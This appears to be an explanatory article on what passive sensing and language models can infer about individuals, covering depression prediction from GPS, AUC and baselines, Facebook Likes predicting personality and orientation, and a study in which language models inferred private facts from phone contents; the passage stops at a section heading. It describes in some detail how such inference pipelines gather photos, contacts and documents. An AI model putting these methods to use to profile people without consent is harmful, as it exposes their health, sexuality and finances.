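# What continuous passive sensing can predict about individuals and where prediction breaks down

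## What passive sensing records and how a prediction is scored

Passive sensing means recording a person's behaviour or physiology through a phone, a watch or an online account without asking them to do anything. A phone can log where its owner goes, how much they move and when the screen lights up, and a watch can add their pulse. Researchers have used such records to estimate personality, depressive symptoms, mood over the next hour and where a person will go next. *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Kiang and colleagues, 2016) separates passive data, such as location traces and call logs, from active data, such as survey answers and voice samples, which need the person's participation. Most studies of mood and illness need both kinds, because a model can learn to estimate mood from passive data only if some people have reported their mood.

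Passive sensing has had several names. According to Mohr, Shilton and Hotopf (2020), in *Digital phenotyping, behavioral sensing, or personal sensing*, computer scientists began to explore phone sensors in the early 2000s under labels such as reality mining, context sensing and mobile sensing. Medical researchers later borrowed a term from genetics, where a phenotype is an organism's observable traits. Mohr and colleagues date the medical term to "The digital phenotype", a 2015 article by Jain and colleagues. Torous and colleagues introduced the phrase "digital phenotyping" a year later and noted that they meant something different from Jain's "digital phenotype". They defined it as the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" in everyday settings, with data from smartphones and other personal devices. In use, the term nearly always implies a health purpose,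 usually a psychiatric one, whereas passive sensing covers any purpose. Mohr and colleagues object that the medical term hides from patients that the method is a sensitive form of surveillance. They prefer "personal sensing", though they acknowledge that digital phenotyping had already become the most common label in medical publications.

### The data streams

Location comes mainly from GPS. Movement comes from the accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three axes. Software uses its readings to count steps, measure activity levels and estimate sleep. Watches use an optical sensor to measure heart rate and heart rate variability, the small variations in the time between beats. Clinical studies mostly use wrist devices. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of diagnosed mental disorders, of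 which 28 used heart rate, 25 used a movement index and 17 used step counts.

The phone also logs when the screen goes on and off, which app is open and for how long, and how many calls the owner makes or misses and with how many different people. Some apps time keystrokes. Online accounts hold posts, searches and Likes, and a few research apps save a screenshot every few seconds. *Data mining for health*, an ethics paper, calls data such as typing speed "content-free" and location, search history and social media posts "content-rich". The distinction matters for prediction as well as privacy, because a search for a clinic can reveal an illness outright, while slower typing has many possible causes and is at best a weak hint.

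Raw sensor streams are large but incomplete. In *Estimating longitudinal depressive symptoms from smartphone data in a transdiagnostic cohort*, Pellegrini, Huang and colleagues (2022) followed 41 people for eight weeks and collected about 675 million accelerometer readings and 14.7 million GPS readings. To save battery, their app alternated between two minutes with GPS on and ten minutes with it off. Only 16 of the 41 participants supplied at least half of the GPS data expected under that schedule.

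Researchers first reduce the 675 million readings to features, numbers such as hours spent at home per day or calls made per night, because no model works on the readings directly in a study of this size. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, derived 130 features in 12 groups, including call activity, app use, movement, sleep duration and heart rate variability. They also turned missing data into features, reasoning that a person who stops wearing the watch may be withdrawing. Researchers have no agreed list of features. Alam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, compared 47 clinical studies and found wide differences in devices, data cleaning and feature definitions, so two papers that both report "mobility" may have measured different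 things.

### From location points to a depression score

In a small early study, *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (2015), Saeb, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 American adults through Craigslist and used an app to record each phone's position every five minutes for two weeks. They excluded points where the phone was moving faster than 1 km/h. A clustering algorithm grouped the remaining points into places, adding places until every point was within 500 metres of the centre of its group. They defined "home" as the place where the person spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., provided it was also among the person's three most visited places. That rule would mislabel a night-shift worker's home, but the sample had no night-shift workers.

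Time at home is then a simple percentage. Location entropy takes one more step, and measures how evenly a person spreads time over places:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time at place i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the person's places. Suppose two invented people, Ana and Ben, have three places each. Ana spends 50% of her time at home, 30% at the office and 20% at a gym, so her entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03. Ben spends 90% at home, 5% at a supermarket and 5% at a friend's flat, so his is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.39. Normalised entropy divides these values by the maximum for three places, ln 3 or 1.10, which gives 0.94 for Ana and 0.36 for Ben. This allows comparisons between people with different numbers of places. Entropy doesn't depend on which place is which, so a surgeon who spent 90% of her time at the hospital and 5% at each of two other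 places would get the same score as Ben.

The label, the answer the model has to predict, came from the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27. Scores below 5 count as no depression, and scores of 20 or more as severe. Saeb and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies a feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the weight and constant that best reproduce the labels in the training data. A probability above 0.5 counted as a prediction that the participant had symptoms, meaning a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more. They tested the model on each participant in turn, each time fitting it on all the others.

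With normalised entropy as its only feature, the model classified 86.5% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 18 of the 40 recruits had enough GPS data, nine with symptoms and nine without. Normalised entropy was the best of eight location features the researchers tried, and a model using all eight was less accurate, at 78.8%. The participants had filled in the questionnaire at the start of the two weeks, before their phones recorded any data. In this literature, "prediction" often means estimating a score the model has not been given, which may have been recorded before the sensor data.

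### AUC and correlation

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group. AUC (area under the curve) depends on neither. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three depressed people, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four others. The depressed person at 0.9 ranks above all four of the others, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each rank above three. Ten of the twelve possible pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. When a condition is rare, most of a model's alarms can be wrong even if its AUC is high, because even a good ranking puts many healthy people near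 the top.

When the label is a score rather than a yes or no, studies usually report the correlation, r, between predicted and measured scores. The square of r is the variance explained, the share of the spread in measured scores that the predictions account for. At r = 0.3, that share is 9%. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a person whom the model places above the median has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of actually being above it.

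The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation r can be represented as the projections of a random point in a plane onto two lines that meet at an angle whose cosine is r. The point is above average on one variable and below average on the other only if it lands in one of two wedges, each with that angle. Together the wedges cover arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the formula above gives the remaining fraction.

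| Correlation (r) | Variance explained | Chance that a person predicted above the median is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

A correlation of r = 0.3 gives ten more correct predictions per hundred people than a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time. That can be useful for a group average over thousands of people, but it is weak support for a decision about one of them. Features in this field often have even lower correlations. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024) pooled the published results in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* and found r = 0.10 between time at home and depression.

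Many studies also report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the measured score. It is in questionnaire points, which a clinician can judge, but it means little unless compared with the error of a simple guess.

### Telling people apart and telling days apart

A correlation between time at home and depression can mean that people who spend more time at home tend to be more depressed than people who spend less, or that a person is more depressed in the weeks when they stay home more than usual. Between-person prediction uses the first pattern to tell people apart, while within-person prediction uses the second to tell one person's better periods from their worse ones.

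A correlation across people can differ, even in sign, from the correlation within one person over time. Suppose Ben works from home and usually scores 3 on the PHQ-9, while Ana, who is out half the time, usually scores 11. Between the two of them, more time at home goes with fewer symptoms. Yet both may feel worse in weeks when they stay home more than usual. A model trained to tell Ana from Ben would then predict fewer symptoms for Ben in the weeks when he feels worse.

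A screening programme that looks for undiagnosed cases needs to predict differences between people. An app that monitors a patient in treatment, or a system meant to respond to how its user feels today, needs to predict changes within one person. Terhorst and colleagues found 19 studies, but only three reported within-person correlations, and these differed too much to combine.

### New people and later times

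A model can fit its training data closely and still fail on other data, so it should be scored on data that was not used to fit it. Which data to hold out depends on how the model will be used. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the relation between training and test data should mimic the relation between the training data and the data the model will be used on in the clinic.

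A new-person test scores a model only on people whose data was not used to train it, as in the leave-one-out procedure of the 2015 GPS study. It shows how well an app would predict for a new user on the first day. The test is less strict when the held-out people come from the same small study, because they share a recruitment channel, a season and an app with the people in the training set. A stricter version uses a separate dataset, which Shen and colleagues found in one of the 42 studies they examined.

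A later-time test scores the model only on data recorded after its training period. Schreynemackers and colleagues built a separate model for each patient with recurrent depression, trained it on at least 60 days of data and tested it on the following 30 days. Testing on later data matters because what a feature indicates can change over time. A month of evenings at home may reflect low mood in one season and a new baby in the next, and treatment can change a person's habits and symptoms together. Success on later days from eleven patients does not show that the approach would work for a twelfth, and a model that works for new people in one month may fail for the same people a year later. Randomly splitting everyone's days into training and test sets does not test prediction for new people or later periods, since the model can draw on other days from the same people and the same weeks.

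Allgaier and Pryss (2024) combined the two in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*. They sorted the users of several health apps by sign-up date, trained on the first 80% and tested on the most recent 20%. A company that releases a model and then gains customers is in roughly the same situation.

### Two simple guesses

Any test result needs to be compared with a simple guess. For a new person with no history, the only simple guess is the group's average or most common answer. Once a person has answered a few questionnaires, much better guesses are possible without sensor data.

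The person-mean baseline predicts that each person will score their own past average. Suppose Ana scores 10, 11 and 12 over three weeks, and Ben scores 2, 3 and 4. Guessing 11 for Ana and 3 for Ben every week explains 96% of the variance in the six scores, a correlation of 0.98, but doesn't identify Ana's worst week. A sensor model that had only learned to tell Ana's phone from Ben's could do as well, and its r = 0.98 would look like a strong result in a paper.

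DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that guessing each person's own average explained over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. They then trained models on GPS features from two public datasets, one of 15 students and one of 31 members of a university community, to predict stressed and happy days. The students' personal models were wrong about stress on 29.1% of days, compared with 29.2% for a constant guess, which gives the same answer for a person every day. For happiness in the other group, the models were wrong on 18.7% of days and the constant guess on 16.5%. None of six such comparisons showed a reliable gain from the models, although the same models easily beat a guess based on the whole group. About 77% of the studies they reviewed did not compare their models with a guess based on each person's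 own data.

DeMasi and colleagues' samples were small and not clinical, and people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the constant guess less accurate. Its accuracy also depends on the label being predicted. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) asked 133 adults about their feelings five times a day. Guessing each person's mean explained 40% of the variance in negative feelings, half the highest figure DeMasi and colleagues found. That leaves more variance for a sensor model to explain, but only what it explains beyond the 40% counts as its contribution.

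The no-change baseline predicts that the next value will equal the last one. It does well when a state changes slowly. If a patient's score climbs by one point a week from 4 to 12, the no-change guess is off by one point every time, while the average of all earlier weeks falls further behind and misses the final score by 4.5 points. Allgaier and Pryss tried both guesses on seven sets of repeated questionnaires, without sensor data. The last answer was the better guess in the three sets with typical gaps of a day or less and in a weekly stress survey. The person's average was better in the other three, where one to two weeks passed between answers. Both guesses often predicted as well as a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, which the researchers had deliberately left untuned.

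A model has to beat the stronger of the two to show that its sensors improve prediction. The comparison should also be fair to the model. Schreynemackers and colleagues computed each patient's average from the training period alone, as a real forecaster would have to. DeMasi and colleagues used the whole record, which gives the guess a small advantage because the average includes days that had not yet happened at the time of the prediction.

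### The ceiling set by the label

Even a flawless sensor could not score r = 1.0 against a flawed questionnaire. Psychologists treat a measured score as the sum of a true value and random error, and define reliability as the share of the variance that belongs to the true value. If the error is unrelated to the features, then

measured correlation = correlation with the true value × √reliability

If a predictor has a correlation of 1 with the true value, its correlation with the measured label can be no higher than the square root of the label's reliability.

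Zhu and colleagues measured negative feelings with four items (sad, sluggish, worried, frustrated), each rated from 1 to 7. The reliability of differences between people was 0.88, which limits the correlation between predictions and ratings to 0.94 when comparing people. The reliability of changes within one person was 0.64, so even a device that measured every participant's true feelings without error would reach a within-person correlation of only 0.80 with the ratings, and would appear to leave 36% of the variance unexplained. The within-person limit is lower because a moment's rating on four items contains more noise than an average over two weeks.

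Measurement error in the label is too small to explain most weak results. A within-person correlation of 0.3 with this label implies a correlation of 0.3/0.80, or 0.38, with the true feeling, which raises the variance explained from 9% to 14%. This correction assumes that the errors are random. If someone habitually plays down bad days, a model trained on that person's answers will learn the habit along with the mood.

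## Personality and private attributes from Facebook Likes

Personality traits change little over months or years, so a study needs only one questionnaire per person, and the predictions are always about differences between people. Most researchers use the Big Five, psychology's standard set of traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). The scores to be predicted come from people's ratings of statements about themselves.

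The best-known attempt used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse a page, a band or a film. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) uses data from volunteers who had taken psychological tests in the Facebook app myPersonality and shared their profiles and Likes. Likes were public by default at the time.

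### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The researchers built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. About 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells (0.3%) held a 1. A regression on the raw columns would need almost as many weights as there were users and would mostly fit chance patterns in the training data.

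They therefore shortened each row with singular value decomposition, a method that finds groups of columns that tend to go together and ranks these patterns by how much of the table they account for:

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

Here M is the table. Each column of V is a pattern that gives every Like a weight, and Σ holds the strength of each pattern. Each row of U describes how strongly one user shows each pattern. Suppose five users Like both "Science" and "The Colbert Report", and five others Like both "Harley Davidson" and "Lady Antebellum". The table's four columns contain only two patterns, so two numbers per user reproduce it exactly. Real Likes overlap less neatly, and Kosinski and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest patterns, or 30 for three attributes with few labelled users.

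The last step was an ordinary regression on those 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. For age it has the form

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

and for yes-or-no attributes they used logistic regression. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the users, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every user had a prediction. That is a new-person test, though an easy one, since all the users came from one country and one app.

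The labels for political views, religion and gender came from users' Facebook profiles, with sexual orientation taken from the "Interested in" field. Researchers judged ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users, and they asked about drinking, drugs and parents' separation in online surveys.

### What 88% and 95% measure

The paper's abstract gives the model's results as percentages of cases: 95% for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 88% for gay from heterosexual men, and 85% for Democrats from Republicans. These percentages are AUCs. The 88% means that, given pairs of one gay and one heterosexual man, the model ranks 88% of the pairs in the right order. Later writers have misread the percentages as rates of correct prediction. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, describes the study as predicting sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes from Likes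 "in more than 80% of the cases".

Accuracy, by contrast, depends on the relative sizes of the groups. When one group is much larger than the other, guessing the larger group every time is usually correct. The right-hand column below shows how often that guess would be correct.

| Attribute | AUC | Accuracy of always naming the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 84% |
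| Man or woman | 0.93 | 62% |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 | 96% |
| Liberal or conservative (reported as Democrat or Republican) | 0.85 | 65% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 0.75 | 98% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21, or stayed together | 0.60 | 56% |

Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a group of 1,000 such men would include 43 gay men and 957 heterosexual men. If the model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, then with an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the gay men would flag 34 of them and about 197 heterosexual men. About 15% of the flagged men would be gay. That is more than three times the base rate, so the scores are informative, but anyone who assumed that a particular flagged man was gay would usually be wrong.

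The paper warns that software could reveal an orientation a person has chosen to hide, but every man in the test had stated an interest in men or in women on his profile. Men who conceal their orientation may also avoid the Likes that would reveal it. However, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, and the model relied mostly on popular pages that were only moderately informative, such as "Britney Spears".

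Psychological traits were much harder to predict. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.29 to 0.30 for the other three Big Five traits, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life, compared with 0.75 for age. The arcsine formula also converts a correlation into the chance that the model correctly picks the higher scorer of two random people, which is roughly comparable to an AUC. For openness that chance is 64%, compared with 93% for telling a man from a woman. Some pairs have nearly equal openness scores, a difficulty that doesn't arise when telling a man from a woman, but the gap is too large for near-ties alone to explain.

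Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a person's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as their test score, because the scores of people who took the questionnaire twice correlated at only 0.50, not far above the 0.43 for Likes. But the questionnaire had just 20 items for all five traits, and a low retest correlation mostly reflects noise. If 0.50 is the reliability, the test score correlates with the true trait at √0.50, or 0.71, and the Likes correlate with it at 0.43/0.71, or 0.61. The test then accounts for 50% of the variance in true openness and the Likes for 37%. That is a good result for the Likes, but for the other traits their correlation with the test score was only about half the retest correlation.

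### The computer against the friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's personality predictions with the judgments of people who knew the participants. The sample was 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends.

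According to *Facebook's Infection*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, volunteers could invite friends and relatives to rate them on a ten-item version of the questionnaire, and 17,622 volunteers received a rating from one such person. The university also reports that the model needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse.

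In both cases, "accurate" means agreement with what people said about themselves. The model had a large advantage on this measure because it was trained on thousands of completed questionnaires to predict how people with given Likes would answer. The friends had no such training and rated five traits using only ten items. A friend who correctly judged someone to be less conscientious than that person admitted would also be scored as less accurate.

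The friends' score of 0.49 is near the top of the normal range. Körner and Schütz, in *Friends Know Us Even When They Are Different From Us*, cite earlier pooled figures of 0.39 to 0.51 for friends, depending on the trait. The model's 0.56 is surprisingly high, but its lead over the friends is small. By the same arcsine formula, a correlation of 0.56 puts 69 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, and 0.49 puts 66 there.

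Youyou and colleagues partly answered the objection about self-report by testing how well each kind of judgment predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments did better than the friends', and for some outcomes better than the person's own questionnaire. This may be because Likes carry direct information about politics and drug use, which affects the predicted trait scores independently of personality. That is a simpler explanation than the model having measured people's true personality more accurately than their own answers did.

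### Why the pooled results are lower

Meta-analyses report weaker correlations than 0.56. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. For Facebook alone, Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining*, found 0.33. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a review from the University of Bath, pooled 534 results from 42 studies and found 0.30. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, which covers 41 studies, gives the lowest estimate, a correlation of about 0.22. At that level, digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, compared with 31% at a correlation of 0.56.

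The 2013 study's Big Five correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.43, almost the same range that Azucar and colleagues found. Only the 2015 result is much higher, although that study used the same app and the same kind of data. Several differences help explain why.

One is the questionnaire. The 2013 study used 20 items and the 2015 study 100, and a longer test contains less noise. The standard formula for the reliability of a test made k times longer is

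new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

Making the openness scale five times as long would raise its reliability from 0.50 to 0.83. The correlation between openness scores and predictions from the same Likes would then rise from 0.43 to 0.56, even if the predictions were no better. Openness gains the most because its short scale was so noisy. For extraversion, with a retest reliability of roughly 0.8, the correlation would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. Better measurement of the traits therefore explains part of the gap, and most of it for openness.

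Accuracy also depends on the number of Likes. In the 2013 data, a single Like gave a prediction better than chance, and each further Like improved accuracy by a smaller amount. The median user in that sample had 68 Likes, so half the users fell short of the 70 that the model needed to match a friend. Averages are higher because they depend heavily on a few very active users. The mean in the same sample was 170 Likes, and the University of Cambridge put the average Facebook user at about 227, which would be enough for the model to outdo a parent.

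A third difference is the amount of training data. Few research groups have had tens of thousands of people who both took a personality test and shared their Likes, and a model trained on a few hundred people cannot estimate the small contributions of many Likes. Many groups solved this by reusing the myPersonality data, but analyses of the same volunteers cannot be pooled as independent findings. Marengo and Montag point out that Azucar and colleagues left out many studies for this reason. Meta-analyses therefore give the largest dataset less weight than its share of the published papers, and most of the remaining samples are smaller.

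The Bath review also pooled studies of human judges, covering 24,124 people in 30 samples, and found that humans did better than computers, the reverse of the 2015 result. Human judgments correlated with self-ratings at 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, all above the computers' 0.30. These judges may not be comparable with the Facebook friends in Youyou's study. *Human and Computer Personality Prediction From Digital Footprints* describes a line of research on whether people can judge someone from online traces, in which the judge may be a stranger looking at a profile. The human and computer figures also come from separate sets of studies, with different participants and questionnaires. The review therefore doesn't overturn the one large head-to-head comparison, but it suggests that computers did better there because the dataset was exceptionally large, and that the usual model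 in this literature agrees with self-ratings less well than the usual human judge.

Nearly all these results come from testing models on new people from the same dataset used to build them. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) reports that models that predict traits from text do substantially worse, though still better than chance, when applied to another kind of text. A model built on Likes can also become outdated because the pages that distinguish people change. In 2013, liking the page "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" was one of the strongest predictors of male heterosexuality, but there is little reason to expect it to predict this as well a decade later.

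### Personality from phone logs

Phone logs might be expected to reveal more than Likes, which people choose to show others, because the logs record what people do without an audience. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) tested this with 624 volunteers in Germany. An app on the volunteers' own Android phones recorded 25 million events over 30 days, covering calls, app use, music, location, charging, and the length but not the content of text messages. The researchers turned the logs into 1,821 features and compared their models with a baseline that always guessed the average score in the training data.

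They predicted scores on a 300-item questionnaire for the five traits and 30 narrower facets. Twenty of the 35 models beat the constant guess. The median correlations in the abstract, 0.37 for traits and 0.40 for facets, are medians over repeated test splits for the best-predicted trait, extraversion, and the best-predicted facet, sociableness, not typical results across the traits. The correlation was 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. The models predicted only two of the six facets of emotional stability, and they failed altogether for agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.05.

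The useful features were mostly plausible. People who made more calls, especially at night, tended to be more extraverted, and people who first picked up their phones earlier and at a more regular hour each day tended to be more conscientious. The models linked a "love of order" to unplugging the phone with the battery above 60%. Location features, which dominate research on depression, contributed the least of the six groups.

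The volunteers were young (24 on average) and highly educated, which narrows the range of behaviour a model can learn from. Stachl and colleagues consider their figures conservative and expect them to rise with more people, longer records and access to content, such as messages, photos or whatever is on the screen. Access to content is the most convincing of these, because a photo or calendar entry may directly reveal a fact about a person that a month of call times only hints at.

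### Language models reading interviews and chats

A language model can rate personality from such content without training on questionnaires, using what it has learned from other text about how people express their traits. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. It compared the models' trait scores with the answers that 518 of the participants gave to a ten-item questionnaire in the same session.

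The best correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. No model exceeded 0.15 on any of the other four traits, and some correlations were negative. A small OpenAI model gave nearly identical scores when the researchers ran it three times on the same interviews, so erratic answers don't explain the poor accuracy. The models also rated people too favourably, putting nearly 300 more participants in the "high" group for agreeableness or conscientiousness than the questionnaire did. Asking the models to reason step by step did not improve the correlations. Giving them 1,000 tokens of transcript instead of 100 (a token is a word or part of one) helped a good deal, but the full interview worked no better than 1,000 tokens.

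These numbers probably understate what can be learned from an interview. Each trait was measured with only two questionnaire items, so the labels are noisy. The three models were small or mid-sized and had no examples to learn from, and much stronger models now exist. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained specifically for this task on millions of job interviews reached an average correlation of 0.37. That matches the correlation for the best-predicted trait in the phone study but is well below 0.56.

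Other tests without task-specific training have also gone poorly. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each Big Five trait was present in student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best systems that predate large language models. The paper also describes an experiment in which 155 Czech participants wrote four short letters each. The participants' partners and two outside raters both judged the writers' personalities better than GPT-4 did.

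High scores in this area need checking because the data can contain the answer the model is meant to predict. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* describes models that seemed accurate on posts labelled with Myers-Briggs types, a popular sixteen-type scheme. Many users had mentioned their own type in their posts, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers masked those mentions.

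Conversation gives better results when the system steers it. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, built around questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A second model read the transcripts and scored each trait. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the model's profile as accurate as the questionnaire's. This shows that they found the profile acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the profile was correct, because both descriptions were plausible.

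Those chats were effectively interviews, so they fall outside passive sensing. AI companies' records mostly contain people asking for help with other things. In an experiment that Di Cursi and colleagues review, Peters and colleagues had 600 Americans talk to a GPT-4-based chatbot that set out to assess their personality, tried to get to know them, or acted as a neutral assistant. Correlations averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot was assessing people and were lowest when it was simply assisting them. A request to fix a spreadsheet reveals little about agreeableness. But a real history may contain thousands of requests, some of them about the user's family, health or work, so one experimental session is a poor guide to what years of use would reveal.

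### Weak predictions about many people

Researchers who build these models do not generally claim that the models can determine an individual's character. Marengo and Montag write that current data do not support predictions about individuals, though they expect this may change. Defenders of weak prediction argue that it still matters when applied to very many people. Kosinski and colleagues stress that anyone with access to the data can make such inferences about large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. Stachl and colleagues write that even their smallest successful correlation, about 0.2, equals the average effect in personality psychology.

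Even a modest correlation can help an advertiser choose an audience. Suppose an advertiser ranks a million people by predicted extraversion, with a correlation of 0.33 between prediction and questionnaire score, and keeps the top 100,000. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 23,000 of those chosen will be among the 100,000 most extraverted, compared with 10,000 if the advertiser had chosen at random. The group's mean questionnaire score will be 0.58 standard deviations above average. If extraverts are more likely to buy the product, an advertiser who pays a fraction of a cent per view would gain from this selection, even if ads tailored to extraverts work no better than ordinary ones.

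The other 77,000 people in the group do not belong there, which wastes a little of an advertiser's money. But if an employer used the same ranking to shortlist applicants, or a government used it to identify members of a minority, each error would affect a person who would seldom learn that a prediction had been made. Kosinski and colleagues warn that predictions like theirs could endanger someone's freedom or life even when they are incorrect.

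## Private facts inferred by a language model from phone contents

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied what an ordinary app could learn from the calendar entries, contacts, photos and location on a phone. They built a system called Priva-See that passes this data to language models. They recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. The participants installed the app on their own phones and then rated its statements about them.

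### From permissions to five statements

The app asked for access to contacts, location, photos and the calendar, plus reminders on iPhones. Large social media apps commonly request most of the same permissions. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. In choosing the photos, it prioritised screenshots, photos marked as favourites and photos in folders with names such as "private" or "secret". It also looked for pictures taken far from the owner's probable home, which might show a holiday or another event. It sharpened images of receipts and identity documents so a model could read the text.

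On the researchers' servers, software reduced each contact to a name, an area code and an organisation. People often use the organisation field to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder". Other software converted the GPS coordinates into a street address. Two open models from Meta then generated guesses about sensitive subjects. Llama 3.3 analysed the calendar, contacts and location, and an image-capable version of Llama 3.2 analysed the photos. Finally, a model selected the guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant saw five of these guesses, and afterwards the model's explanation for each. The analysis took under three minutes on average.

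Because of that last step, participants rated only the statements the model had picked as its best. The ratings measure how often these statements were right, but not how many private facts the system missed. For example, the researchers did not measure how many participants with diabetes received no statement about it.

### What the participants received

The 465 participants received about 2,300 statements. Of these, 24.7% concerned location, 17.4% money, 11.3% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health, with some statements counted in more than one category. Some were very specific. The model used calendar entries that included "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" to infer that the owner took that drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a photo of an insurance card to identify the make of the car and the policy number. Participants rated both statements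 accurate.

Overall, they rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither accurate nor inaccurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate.

The researchers also sorted the statements by the data cited in the model's explanations. Statements based on area codes were the most accurate (62.3%), followed by those based on calendar entries and reminders (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) and screenshots (52.9%). Location was cited most often, in 36.3% of explanations, but was not among the four most accurate sources. The explanations do not reliably show which data the model used. One, about an overdue electricity bill, cited the user's browser history, which the app did not collect.

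### Wrong income, wrong date, wrong person

Participants explained in their own words what was wrong with the statements they marked down. Wrong assumptions about income accounted for 33.3% of the errors, wrong dates or times for 18.7%, and wrong people for 11.9%. Some errors fell into more than one category.

The model could misjudge a person's income by taking a true fact, such as the high average income of a neighbourhood, and applying it to the individual. A more typical sample would probably have produced fewer such errors, because by the researchers' figures 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans.

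Some inferences are outdated because calendars and contact lists keep old entries. One participant replied, "[I] was involved but no longer am." Others describe the wrong person because a phone also holds a good deal of information about its owner's family and friends. The model inferred from photos that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the person in the pictures was the participant's daughter.

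Radway and colleagues call inferences that get the date or person wrong "accurate-adjacent" and point out that they can still be worth money to an advertiser, since the parent of a rider may buy riding equipment. An assistant would make a much more serious mistake if it attributed a user's mother's cancer to the user.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

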